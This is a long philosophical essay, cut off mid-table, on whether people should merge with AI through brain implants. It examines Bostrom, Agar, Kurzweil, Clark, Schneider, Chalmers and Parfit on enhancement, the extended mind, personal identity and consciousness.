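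This breadth matters because Bostrom's best evidence concerns long life. In a survey he cites, only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said it would be worth watching their diet, exercising and avoiding alcohol to get there. He suspects that people want a long life more than they like to admit. He is probably right, but people can live longer without changing how they think, so the survey doesn't help someone decide whether to get a tenth implant. Bostrom needs his arguments about cognition and emotion for that decision.

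He claims only that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from entering one. He sets aside whether anyone can build the technology, what it would cost and what it would do to society.

Bostrom imagines a person becoming more than human in stages. At first a minor knee problem clears up, names come to mind when needed, and difficult material starts to make sense. The person hears new layers in music and feels more warmth towards the people they love. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, they play in a jazz band and work on a first novel. All of this is still within the human range. By their 170th birthday, they have invented new art forms and speak a language, descended from English, for thoughts that unaugmented people can't have. Their music is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". They still help people in trouble,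 and they belong to an organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Beyond this point, Bostrom says, our ability to imagine such a life fades.

The story is persuasive because each stage gives the person more of something they already wanted. But during the first stage, while still within the human range, the person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and finds new friends to discuss subjects that now seem more important. Bostrom counts this as part of the improvement, and perhaps it is, but the old friends might disagree. The change should bother anyone who was moved by what Agar and McDonald say about relationships.

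His main argument about cognition starts from talented people, who seem at least as keen to improve as everyone else. A gifted musician usually practises more than someone with no ear for music. Money and fame explain some of this, so Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints. He expects that the most gifted would still work at least as hard as the others. If people who have an ability are generally the best judges of what more of it is worth, and they keep wanting more, it would be odd for the rewards to run out exactly where the present human range ends. (The reasoning resembles that of the reversal test.)

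Bostrom admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that some people may have become talented because they badly wanted to be. He also extrapolates a long way from it. A grandmaster who would love to be slightly stronger can judge the appeal of slightly stronger chess, but has no experience of surveying 200 million positions a second. Agar expects the rewards to peak near the top of the human range, which is compatible with the grandmaster's enthusiasm.

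Another argument starts from how little people know about what lies beyond human experience. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that the thoughts and experiences humans can have are a tiny part of what is possible, and that people may understand posthuman concerns about as well as chimpanzees understand human ones. Children, similarly, can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. In the 2008 essay, he compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so much land probably contains something of great value.

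The vast number of possible posthuman minds is a good reason to think that some of them have wonderful lives. Others probably have bad ones, and the argument doesn't show which changes lead to the good lives or whether those changes could be reversed. An engineer considering implants therefore can't conclude that the first posthuman mind she reaches will have a wonderful life. Bostrom also assumes a society of posthumans that suits its members as well as present society suits humans. She won't have that society around her if she is one of the first to accept the implants.

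### Whether a good life would be good for her

A life can be excellent without being a good one for a particular person to take up. Bostrom's example is Joe Bloggs, who might agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. Bloggs would still gain nothing by turning into Haydn, because he would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills on the way, and there would be no Bloggs left to enjoy the music. Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman needn't be like this. He gives seven conditions under which the case for keeping both numerical and narrative identity would be strongest:

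- The change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- It happens gradually, over a long period.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The new capacities still let her use the old ones from time to time.
- She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change fits the story she tells about her life.

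The engineer's first implant, which does arithmetic and recalls what she has read, could easily satisfy all seven. The second implant drafts her designs before she starts, so she would have to switch it off now and then and design a bridge herself. The implant that advises her on which ambitions to keep is a more serious problem. It would also influence whether she accepts the next implant, which makes it much harder to tell whether she is choosing freely and competently.

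Someone who satisfied all seven conditions would keep nearly everything that defenders of human nature want to preserve. Bostrom describes a path on which capacity rises while human nature stays roughly level. He makes a good case that such a path is conceivable, but he doesn't show that it is achievable. He also says that a change could be worth making even if it failed some of the conditions, and that people should not judge technological changes more strictly than migration, a new career or a religious conversion.

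He supports this with a comparison to growing up. Adults have far greater mental abilities than infants, remember almost nothing of infancy, and have lost the ability to learn a new language without an accent. The comparison also answers the objection that a posthuman would not be the same person. If an infant survives becoming an adult, then an adult should also survive becoming a posthuman, provided the change is no more profound. If sameness is defined so strictly that the infant does not survive, then failing to survive in that sense is no misfortune, since nobody pities a child for growing up.

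This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a large enough change to a mind always amounts to death. It is less useful for judging what an adult could lose, because an infant has no marriage, no unfinished work and no considered view of what matters in life. Bostrom treats such commitments as a separate problem. He concedes that if Mr Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs, and one of her central wishes is for him not to become posthuman, the change might be bad for him overall. The same could hold for someone with a firm and well-considered desire to stay human.

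Bostrom calls Mr Bloggs a special case, because greater ability would help people complete most of their projects. He also doubts that a posthuman would have to lose interest in human art, since a listener who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. But Agar's devoted reader of Jane Austen seems similar to Mr Bloggs. The two philosophers therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Much of their dispute is about how many people have attachments that a posthuman could not honour, and philosophical argument alone can't settle that.

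Max More, a philosopher who helped found transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits, is less cautious. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he denies that human nature has any "claim on our allegiance". He regards it as one point along an evolutionary path and thinks people may reshape it as they see fit. He also says transhumanists typically base moral status on qualities such as sentience, not on species. In *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), he treats self-transformation as an ideal in itself and says people should keep improving physically, intellectually, psychologically and ethically "while affirming our current worth". He doesn't expect anyone to finish, because an inquiring mind can always picture a better self. Agar worried that enhancement would have no natural stopping point, but More sees that as part of its appeal.

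More gives the engineer a reason to continue that doesn't depend on how much she will enjoy the result. Like many people, she may admire those who never stop working on themselves. But More also values self-direction, by which he means relying on one's own judgement and choosing one's values reflectively. An implant that picked her ambitions would violate that, however clever it made her. More looks forward to integrating intelligent technology "into ourselves in a posthuman synthesis" that extends human freedom, so by his own standards she should refuse any machinery that makes her more intelligent by taking decisions away from her.

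### Phones, implants and extra neocortex

Ray Kurzweil thinks the merger of humans and machines is already well under way. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he calls smartphones "very literally brain extenders" and predicts that in the 2030s devices the size of blood cells will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud. The devices would add to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which does much of its reasoning. He still held this view in an October 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he compared the result to having a phone inside the brain.

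In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects a much larger change than the phone comparison suggests. He thinks that by the time brains connect to the cloud, the nonbiological part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045, he expects people to have extended their minds "many millions-fold". If each implant doubled the engineer's total, she would pass the first figure soon after her tenth implant and the second a few implants after her twentieth. Kurzweil thinks AI would by then be "an extension of ourselves" and no longer a competitor.

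Kurzweil challenges anyone who disagrees to say where the line between human and machine is. He asks, in a passage quoted in *Inevitable human machine merger* (Neuhalfen, 2007), how a brain enhanced a trillion-fold by implants would differ from a computer designed from brain scans and then extended a trillion-fold. He evidently thinks it wouldn't differ much. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he argues that even nonbiological intelligence "should still be considered human", because it comes from human civilisation and will be based partly on a working copy of the human brain.

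A Terran could agree that there is no important difference and draw the opposite conclusion, that the enhanced brain is just a computer with a person attached. The two sides agree on the arithmetic. Kurzweil starts from the same figure for the brain as de Garis, and he expects machine intelligence to be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful by the end of the century, the same ratio that horrified the Terrans. In the same article, he grants that people will become more "machine" than "human".

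His claim about origins also counts too much as human. An AI that killed everyone would come from human civilisation too, but few people would take comfort in calling it human. In Playboy's *the New Human*, he instead defines humanity by what it does, as "a species that goes beyond our limitations". By that definition, someone who merges with a machine is being as human as possible. Bostrom wants much the same future but rejects this argument. He observes that people have resisted many great inventions and persecuted the inventors, so the urge to keep things as they are looks at least as strong as the urge to go beyond our limitations. He also makes Buchanan's point that a trait isn't good just because it is human.

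In a passage on Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, Kurzweil says that when our ancestors last gained more neocortex, two million years ago, "we became humans." He expects neocortex in the cloud to bring a similar leap in abstract thought. The comparison is a reason to be excited about the gain, but it gives little reason to expect that people will stay human, since by his account the last such gain turned one kind of creature into another.

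His medical examples are less dramatic but more reassuring. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he mentions cochlear implants for deaf people and implants for Parkinson's disease. He says the Parkinson's implants replace the neurons that the disease destroys, though deep brain stimulation, the usual implant treatment, sends electrical pulses into circuits that are still there. Nobody thinks these patients are any less human, so having a machine in one's head does not by itself make a person less human. Agar, who does not object to moderate enhancement, could agree.

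The lack of a clear line proves less than Kurzweil suggests. If someone keeps pouring water into a jug that holds a little whisky, no single drop turns the drink into water, but the full jug contains water with a trace of whisky. A brain may be unlike whisky, because a small part of a system can still make its important decisions. But a defender of merging who gives this reply is relying on what the brain would do in the hybrid, not on the difficulty of drawing a line.

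### Otto's notebook

The philosopher Andy Clark has a better theory of how tools become part of people. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), he argues that human brains are built to use outside aids, from writing to mobile phones, and to reorganise themselves around them. For example, a person asked whether she knows the time will say yes before she looks at her watch. Clark's cyborgs, like Pessin's, need no implants. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he applies the idea to chatbots and similar systems, writing that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". One of his examples is the board game Go, in which human players began to make more original moves after programs became better than any human. This suggests that the players had learnt from the machines and not just copied them.

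The theory goes back to "The Extended Mind" (1998), which Clark wrote with the philosopher David Chalmers. They describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, and that his belief was in the notebook. In their view, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head.

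Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily look things up in it, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time, though they are unsure whether this is necessary. So they aren't claiming that everyone's mind contains the whole internet. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being connected to a thinker doesn't make an object part of the thinking.

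If Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, the engineer's first implant easily counts as part of her mind, since it stores documents she has read and, presumably, judged for herself. The second is a harder case, because she never accepted its drafts before they came to mind. If she drops the requirement of past acceptance, anything she carries everywhere and trusts without question would count as part of her mind, including a device whose manufacturer quietly steers it. If she keeps the requirement, most of a very large hybrid fails it, because a brain that supplies a millionth of the processing could have reviewed only a tiny fraction of what the rest contains. Much of the machine might therefore be attached to her without being part of her.

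Another difference is that Otto decides where to go and when to open his notebook. In a hybrid that is almost entirely machine, software might do nearly all the planning and look up the person's tastes in her brain, much as Otto looks up an address. By Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, her brain would then be part of the machine's mind. Continuity with notebooks and phones shows that a person can absorb a tool and remain the same person, but not that she would still be the one using the tool once she was mostly machine.

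Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science, wrote that "we are cyborgs" in *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), long before Clark did. She argued that the boundaries between human and animal and between organism and machine had already broken down. She welcomed this partly because people had used such boundaries to rank one another, for instance men above women. Her essay challenges anyone who, like Fukuyama, appeals to a fixed human essence. But she shouldn't be counted as a supporter of Kurzweil, because she was writing about politics and had no interest in making people vastly more intelligent.

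The blogger Scott Alexander denies that humans merge with their tools. In *Should The Future Be Human* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), he points out that people have not merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops. Surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm, but it would be "a terrible idea". He and Clark mostly disagree about the word "merge", which Clark uses for any sufficiently close partnership. Neither view gives the engineer much reason to have surgery. If Clark is right, she can extend her mind with a device on her desk. If Alexander is right, a calculator in her head is hardly better than one in her hand, and a real merger, unlike using a notebook, would mean rewiring every section of her brain until it was unclear in what sense it was still hers.

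### Intelligence for its own sake

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was willing to see machines replace humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture and leave its biology behind. He extended the comparison in *Robot* (1999), arguing that people should give these offspring every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He saw little point in improving human biology. Kurzweil reports that Moravec thought people who relied on better DNA would only ever be "second-class robots".

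De Garis's Cosmists, who want to build artilects despite the danger, reason in a similar way. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Intelligence is valuable wherever it exists, and more of it is more valuable.
2. The laws of physics allow minds vastly more intelligent than any human.
3. So a universe with such minds would be better than one without them, even if humanity were the price.

The second premise is very plausible. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of work on the dangers of AI, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) agrees with de Garis that the human brain is nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter and energy that physics allows. It would be surprising if evolution had reached that limit, since a baby's brain has to be small enough to fit through the birth canal.

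The first premise is the weak one. People generally value intelligence for what it discovers, makes or lets someone understand. It is much less clear that a brilliant problem-solver has any value if it feels nothing and works on nothing worthwhile. Moravec's family comparison makes the premise more attractive because parents who are proud of a cleverer child usually also love the child for other reasons.

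Even if the argument succeeds, it gives the engineer no reason to have implants. A Cosmist who cares only about how much intelligence exists should advise her to keep her brain as it is and give the money to an AI laboratory. Alexander's chess example supports this. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time real mergers are possible, AI will have surpassed the hybrids too, and merging will only make a few rich eccentrics "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else". De Garis's would-be cyborgs can answer that they want to experience the greater intelligence themselves. But that is an appeal to a better life for the person, which is Bostrom's argument.

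In *The Consciousness Explosion*, Goertzel writes that a "machine takeover" looks quite different if humans are the ones becoming machines, slowly enough to have "the feeling of transitioning to a new kind of humanity". A newcomer to the subject who posts as Strad on the Effective Altruism Forum takes comfort in a similar idea, that a gradual merger might carry human nature and values further into the future than a separate superintelligence would. But Strad also asks whether people would still feel human, and whether being connected to a superintelligence would let them control it.

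Goertzel's own forecasts make it hard to count on a slow transition. Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and, in 2045, the Singularity, his name for the moment when humans merge with AI and change beyond recognition. In the 2015 review, Goertzel expected the gap to be "significantly less than 16 years". Changing from human to posthuman that quickly might well feel like being supplanted. How the change feels is also weak evidence of how much of the engineer is left, since an implant that could adjust her emotions could presumably make any change feel natural.

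### What the enthusiasts want to keep

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. "Well, yes, I am pro-human," Musk replied. According to Business Insider, which Alexander quotes, their disagreement about AI apparently ended the friendship. Some effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, go at least as far as Page. They say on one of their websites that they have "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

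Alexander first thought that no argument could bridge this gap, but then realized he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and have hopes, philosophical debates and political squabbles. They remember humanity fondly and make art that humans can't understand, just as a caveman couldn't understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious AI turns the galaxy into paperclips. Both futures have enormous intelligence and no humans in charge, so anyone who prefers the first must want something besides intelligence.

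The most important addition is probably consciousness. Alexander hopes that it comes with any sufficiently advanced information processing, but fears that it may belong only to a few kinds. Cosmists can test whether they value intelligence alone by asking whether an artilect with no inner life would be as magnificent as a conscious one. The engineer faces the same doubt about consciousness. Her brain will presumably stay conscious, but it may be the only conscious part of the hybrid. She would then receive brilliant answers from machinery that understands nothing, roughly as she could from an AI on her desk. Anyone who merges to experience a greater mind needs the added parts to be conscious and to share a single consciousness with them.

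Individuality is more controversial. Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals rather than a hive mind. Goertzel is drawn to looser arrangements, such as a "mindplex", a group of minds that could put thoughts directly into one another, temporarily adopt each other's goals, or fuse and then separate, "changed fundamentally by the experience". But he doesn't want to do away with persons altogether. The three values he recommends in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) are joy, growth and choice, and at least joy requires someone to feel it.

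Nearly every attractive picture of the future includes love and art. Bostrom's posthuman feels more affection for others than before and invents new art forms. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families, express their creativity and swim in lakes, though some will probably decide to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces. He does not explain how plugging in might affect those other parts of life. Alexander is more worried. He expects any ambitious AI to study physics, because physics is useful, but he suspects that much art comes from the human drive to show off and that music is an accidental by-product of how the brain works, so ruthless optimisation for some other goal could remove both.

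The enthusiasts want to keep much of human nature, including consciousness, affection and creativity, while dropping ageing, stupidity and perhaps anger. This is close to Buchanan's proposal and faces the same difficulty of separating the bad parts from the good. Much of the quarrel between Musk and Page may be about whether very intelligent minds will, by default, have the qualities both men would recognise as valuable. That is a factual question, although the quarrel sounded like one about loyalty to a species. Alexander thinks such minds won't have these qualities unless people deliberately work to put them there.

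He admits that one source of resistance would remain even if they were. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back if a fleet of conscious, advanced aliens, with hopes and dreams of their own, were coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. Williams used wise and well-meaning aliens to defend loyalty to one's own kind, but Alexander appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, which even a superior species ought to respect. He would be most willing to accept successors who did not want to replace people by force. An engineer who asks for her own implants is not being forced, so this objection does not apply to merging as long as people are free to refuse.

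## Whether the person survives the upgrade

Even freely chosen implants would be bad for the engineer if she did not survive to use them. She could lose her numerical identity, which means she would no longer exist and someone else would wake up after the operation. She could lose her narrative identity and live on without recognising herself in her old commitments and life story. Or she could permanently lose consciousness, so that a body and a machine would act as she did but nobody would experience anything.

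A person could lose one of these and keep another. A convert who breaks with her old life remains the same conscious individual but has a very different life story. A conscious copy of the engineer might tell her life story perfectly without being her. On some theories, a patient in a permanent coma is still the same individual, although she has lost both her consciousness and her life story.

In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, the philosopher David DeGrazia (2005) thinks critics of enhancement often confuse numerical identity, being the same individual over time, with narrative identity, a person's sense of who they are. These critics reason that a technology is highly problematic because it alters a person's identity, and altering someone's identity is highly problematic. Enhancements do alter narrative identity, but only a change of numerical identity is obviously a disaster.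 DeGrazia imagines an academic, Darian, who wants genetic treatment to improve her average memory and reduce her need for sleep by a couple of hours. Afterwards she would remember her old life and keep most of her intentions, so she would have survived. She would merely see herself a little differently, as people do when they get fit. DeGrazia also doubts that it is wrong to alter traits such as personality and intelligence in an adult who freely consents, since people already change them through therapy and study.

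He is convincing about Darian, but his argument depends on most of her memories and intentions surviving. The engineer's first implant easily meets that condition. The later one, which advises her on which ambitions to keep, might not, and it also makes her a less independent author of her own story. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) raise a similar worry about lifelogs, devices that record a person's experiences and arrange them into a narrative. They suggest that if the device does the arranging, the result is a biography rather than an autobiography.

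### An implant that takes over by degrees

Some optimists see a gradually growing implant as a way for a person to stop being biological altogether. The implant starts out nearly blank and contributes about 1 per cent of her consciousness. Engineers upgrade it in small steps, with her consent each time, until it contributes 20 per cent, then 50, then 99, and her own memories and habits fill it as it grows. Surgeons finally move the implant into a robot and discard the brain. These optimists think she survives because she never jumps from one body to another, whereas she would not survive a brain scan that merely produced a copy. As a safety check before the last step, they propose that doctors sedate the brain with propofol, an anaesthetic that has no effect on the machine. If she reports through the implant that her experience has hardly changed, the implant must already be supplying most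 of it.

The check is weaker than it looks, because the report comes from the implant. A machine that held her memories and spoke fluently might produce the same words without experiencing anything. Nobody knows how to measure shares of consciousness either, so it is safer to read the percentages as shares of her thinking. The main theories of personal identity then give these verdicts:

| Theory | What has to continue | Implant does 99 per cent, brain intact | Brain discarded |
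|---|---|---|---|
| Soul | An indivisible soul | Survives if the soul stays | Survives if the soul moves to the machine |
| Organism | A living human animal | Survives | Does not go with the robot |
| Brain | Enough of the brain | Survives | Dies |
| Psychological continuity | Chains of memory, intention and character | Survives if the chains hold | Probably survives if they still hold |
| Pattern | The organisation of her thinking | Doubtful, since so much is new | Depends on whether the old pattern remains |

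At 1 per cent she almost certainly survives on all five theories, and none of them treats 50 per cent as a special boundary.

On the brain theory, the percentages matter only if surgeons remove brain tissue as they add machinery. A brain that does 1 per cent of the thinking alongside an enormous machine can be as healthy as it ever was. If chips replace tissue, she would probably survive losing 20 per cent, as some people survive large strokes, but 50 per cent is unclear and 99 per cent would probably kill her. On the organism theory, the implant threatens her survival even less, but the theory strangely implies that if doctors kept her brainless body alive, she would be that body, even if a robot had her memories.

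If survival depends on psychological continuity, what an implant does matters more than how much of a person's thinking it does. An implant that runs structural calculations may do 99 per cent of her thinking and leave every memory and intention unchanged, while one that does 20 per cent could break continuity if it rewrites her memories. A stricter version of the theory, which Weber calls the narrow view in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, also requires the same mental hardware to persist throughout. On this view, she would survive the loss of her brain only if her brain and implant had already become a single piece of hardware.

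The pattern theory treats a person as something like a program, which could run on neurons or on chips. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists even though the water is always changing. The theory suits an upload that copies a mind unchanged, but it is awkward for radical enhancement, because a mind that does a hundred times as much thinking is running a very different program. A defender could reply that the old pattern survives inside the new one, but would then have to explain why the engineer is the whole new pattern and not just the old part of it.

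Another view is that there is no self, only a bundle of experiences, so there is nobody whose survival could be at stake. Turner and Schneider point out that someone who holds this view can decide about implants on other grounds, such as the happiness of future beings.

### The Center for Mind Design

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who calls herself a transhumanist, opens her book *Artificial You* (2019) in an imaginary shop in 2045. The menu, as described in Orbiter's *Your Brain, AI, and the Future*, includes Hive Mind, a chip for experiencing the innermost thoughts of loved ones, and Human Calculator, which gives savant-level mathematical ability. Customers may soon be able to buy Merge, a bundle that moves all their mental functions to the cloud over five years. Schneider asks what a customer should buy, assuming everything is medically safe. She thinks no one can answer sensibly without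 a view about what a person is.

Schneider's main target is the pattern theory, which she attributes to Kurzweil and Bostrom. In an excerpt from her book, published in Nautilus, she tests it on Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but after the scan he is still in the tube with his tumour, and the android gets his house and legal identity. Both have the same pattern, so by the theory both are Jake. But they are two separate beings, so they can't both be the same person. Schneider concludes that having the same pattern is not enough to make someone the same person.

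The obvious fix is to require that a person also follow a continuous path through space and time, which makes Jake the one who walks out of the laboratory. This requirement also means that nobody can survive by uploading, because no upload follows such a path. It is a strong objection to scanning but a much weaker one to the gradual implant, because the engineer and her growing machine follow one continuous path, at least until somebody moves the machine into a robot.

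Schneider also worries that, if a mind depends on a working brain, someone who keeps replacing brain tissue with microchips will at some point kill herself. She calls this "brain drain" in her interview with the science journalist Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. Another worry is that chips might be unable to support consciousness at all, in which case replacing the wrong parts would dim or end the person's experience even if her behaviour stayed the same. Consciousness would then be a "design ceiling" on human augmentation. AI would have no such ceiling, because it would have no consciousness to lose, and the most intelligent beings on Earth might experience nothing.

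The ceiling limits how much conscious tissue a person can safely replace, but she could leave her brain intact and attach any amount of unconscious machinery to it. That would satisfy a company that wanted faster engineers, but not someone who merges with AI to experience a greater mind.

Schneider thinks scientists can find out whether the ceiling exists. In her "chip test", surgeons use a chip to replace tissue in a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness. If the chip can't support consciousness, she expects the patient to notice and say that something is missing. Turner and Schneider consider this much easier than testing theories of identity, because a person and her perfect copy would both sincerely claim to be the original.

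### One per cent a month

Chalmers thinks silicon can probably support consciousness. His argument in *Mind Uploading* (2014) starts by assuming chips that exactly duplicate what the replaced tissue did.

1. Each chip responds to its neighbours just as the old neurons would have, so the person behaves as before and goes on saying that she is conscious.
2. As the chips accumulate, her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain.
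3. If it vanished suddenly, replacing some tiny component, perhaps a single neuron, would turn a full mental life into nothing. That is very hard to believe.
4. If it faded, she might be seeing in black and white while believing that her colour vision was as good as ever. A person who functions normally would be wildly wrong about her own experience.
5. So it most plausibly remains, even when the whole brain is silicon.

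The fourth step is persuasive, though a critic can insist that such a person is strange but possible. The first step is easier to attack, as Chalmers partly acknowledges by treating the possibility of perfect duplicates as an assumption. Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*, sees little reason to expect even an exact functional copy of a brain to have similar experiences. The philosopher Wang argues that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in one particular physical system, so if an upload were conscious, the consciousness would belong to "it" and not to "me".

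Chalmers's argument, which concerns chips that perfectly duplicate neurons, also raises a problem for the chip test. Such chips would by definition make the patient say whatever her own neurons would have made her say, so her reports could not reveal a loss of consciousness. The test can still detect chips that duplicate neurons badly.

He has a separate argument about identity, in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Dave(*n*) is the person after *n* months, and Dave(0) is the original.

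1. For every *n* below 100, Dave(*n*+1) is the same person as Dave(*n*).
2. If each is the same person as the one before, then Dave(100) is Dave.
3. So Dave(100), who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity: if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. To support the first, Chalmers asks how such a small change could kill anyone. If it could, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people all the time without their noticing. He adds that Dave could stay awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness, and he considers this a very strong reason to say that Dave remains the same person.

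Ralph Weir, a philosopher sceptical of transhumanism, has a good reply to the point about small steps. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) says he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, do the neurons' work, but that difference helps only if doing the same work preserves identity, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Weir also reports an objection from Schneider and her co-author Joseph Corabi to the point about an unbroken stream of experience. Experience could continue at every moment and still change owner, belonging to Dave early on and to a new artificial mind later.

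Chalmers also gives an argument against survival. If a scan left the original Dave unharmed, most people would say that the digital Dave was a copy, and it is hard to see why destroying the original would make the copy Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive even if the original were destroyed, but he would hesitate before trying it, and he is "reasonably confident" only about the gradual method. Professional philosophers are divided on the closely related case of a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. In a 2020 survey, more chose death than survival for uploading itself.

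Weber tries to explain why the speed of replacement should matter. He argues that an ordinary object persists partly because its earlier states cause its later ones, and that new parts need time to become integrated before they help cause those later states. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 per cent of the parts producing the next state are old. At five per unit the figure falls to 85 per cent, and at ten to 70 per cent. If all 100 are replaced at once, the figure is zero, and the object has been destroyed and replaced by a replica.

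The engineer's implants would score badly on this measure. Each does as much thinking as everything she had before it combined, so just after every operation half of her thinking comes from new machinery, no matter how long she waits between operations. Weber's model is about replacement, though, and she keeps all her old parts. Chalmers's argument doesn't quite cover her either, because his chips preserve what Dave's brain did and hers are supposed to do things her brain never could. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul of their cognitive system if it went one component at a time with "reasonable psychological continuity" at every stage. The dispute is then about how much continuity is reasonable, rather than about neurons and chips.

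### Parfit's spectrum

*Numerical identity*, from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, explains that two things are either one and the same or not, so numerical identity doesn't come in degrees. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that numerical identity is the wrong thing to care about for this reason. His best-known thought experiment about gradual change is the combined spectrum.

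Derek Parfit imagines a range of operations that scientists could perform on him. At one end, they do nothing. At the other, they destroy him and build a replica of Greta Garbo, aged 30, from new cells. In between, they replace a growing proportion of his cells with cells like hers, so each resulting person has slightly less of his body, memories and character, and slightly more of Garbo's, than the one before. Parfit clearly survives the operations at the near end and clearly doesn't survive the one at the far end. Either there is a sharp line between them, so that a few extra cells determine whether he survives, or there are cases in the middle where "Would that person be me?" has no answer.

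Only something like an indivisible soul could make the line between surviving and not surviving sharp, and Parfit saw no evidence of one. He therefore accepted that in some cases there is no answer to whether the person survives. Someone who knew exactly which cells and memories remained would know everything there was to know. Deciding whether to call the result "Parfit" would be like deciding whether England after the Norman Conquest was the same nation as before.

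Parfit's other argument uses duplication. Suppose the engineer could survive by having her mind transferred to one computer. If technicians transfer it to two, the resulting minds are different individuals, so she can't be both, and neither has a better claim to be her. Strictly speaking, then, she has ceased to exist. But each computer contains everything that would have counted as survival if it had been the only one, and Parfit asks "how can a double success be a failure?" He concludes that what matters is the psychological relation between earlier and later selves, whether or not it amounts to identity.

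That relation has two parts. Connectedness, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains in which each stage has strong links to the next, which for Parfit means at least half as many as normally join one day to the next. A person can remain continuous with an earlier self while losing most of the direct links to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the engineer's implants preserves 90 per cent of the links that remained before it. She has continuity throughout, because each stage is strongly connected to the last, but only 48 per cent of her original links remain after seven implants and 12 per cent after twenty.

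There may be no single implant that kills her, so she has to decide how much of this loss she would accept, and for what. If she cared about a later self in exact proportion to its links with her, the life after twenty implants would have to be about eight times as good as one with all her links intact to be worth choosing. But ordinary life breaks links too. If she would have kept only 60 per cent of them over the same period without implants, the life with implants would have to be five times as good as the life without them. Parfit offers no such formula, and people may reasonably care more about some links than others, but the calculation shows why a long series of steps that each look harmless can still be a bad choice.

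Critics think Parfit gives up too much of the value people place on survival. Ernest Sosa compares him to someone who loves cubes, learns that cubes are just square-faced, six-sided solids, and stops loving cubes. Sosa thinks that person should value those solids instead, and that people who learn that survival is a kind of psychological continuity should likewise value the continuity as much as they valued survival. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness is right to value it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on whether people's concern for their own future rests on a belief in something like a soul. Many people who firmly disbelieve in souls still dread death, which somewhat supports Sosa's view.

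Weir uses Parfit's conclusion against transhumanists. They want to live on as posthumans themselves, a wish he thinks makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact. But to argue that this is possible, they say that identity is only a matter of continuing patterns. He thinks that on either view they should prefer enhancements that change as little as possible, either to preserve the links with their earlier selves or to avoid accidentally replacing the person. This advice goes too far if people also care about things other than those links. Going to university weakens some of them too, and few people would stay at home to preserve them.

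### Agar's wager

The engineer may have to decide before philosophers agree. Agar proposed a way to decide, modelled on Pascal's wager about belief in God, in *Humanity's End* and in a 2011 article, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading: Just Say No!* It applies to someone choosing whether to replace her brain with a machine, when the philosopher John Searle may be right that computers running programs have no real thoughts.

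| | Machine has a conscious mind, and it is hers | Machine does not |
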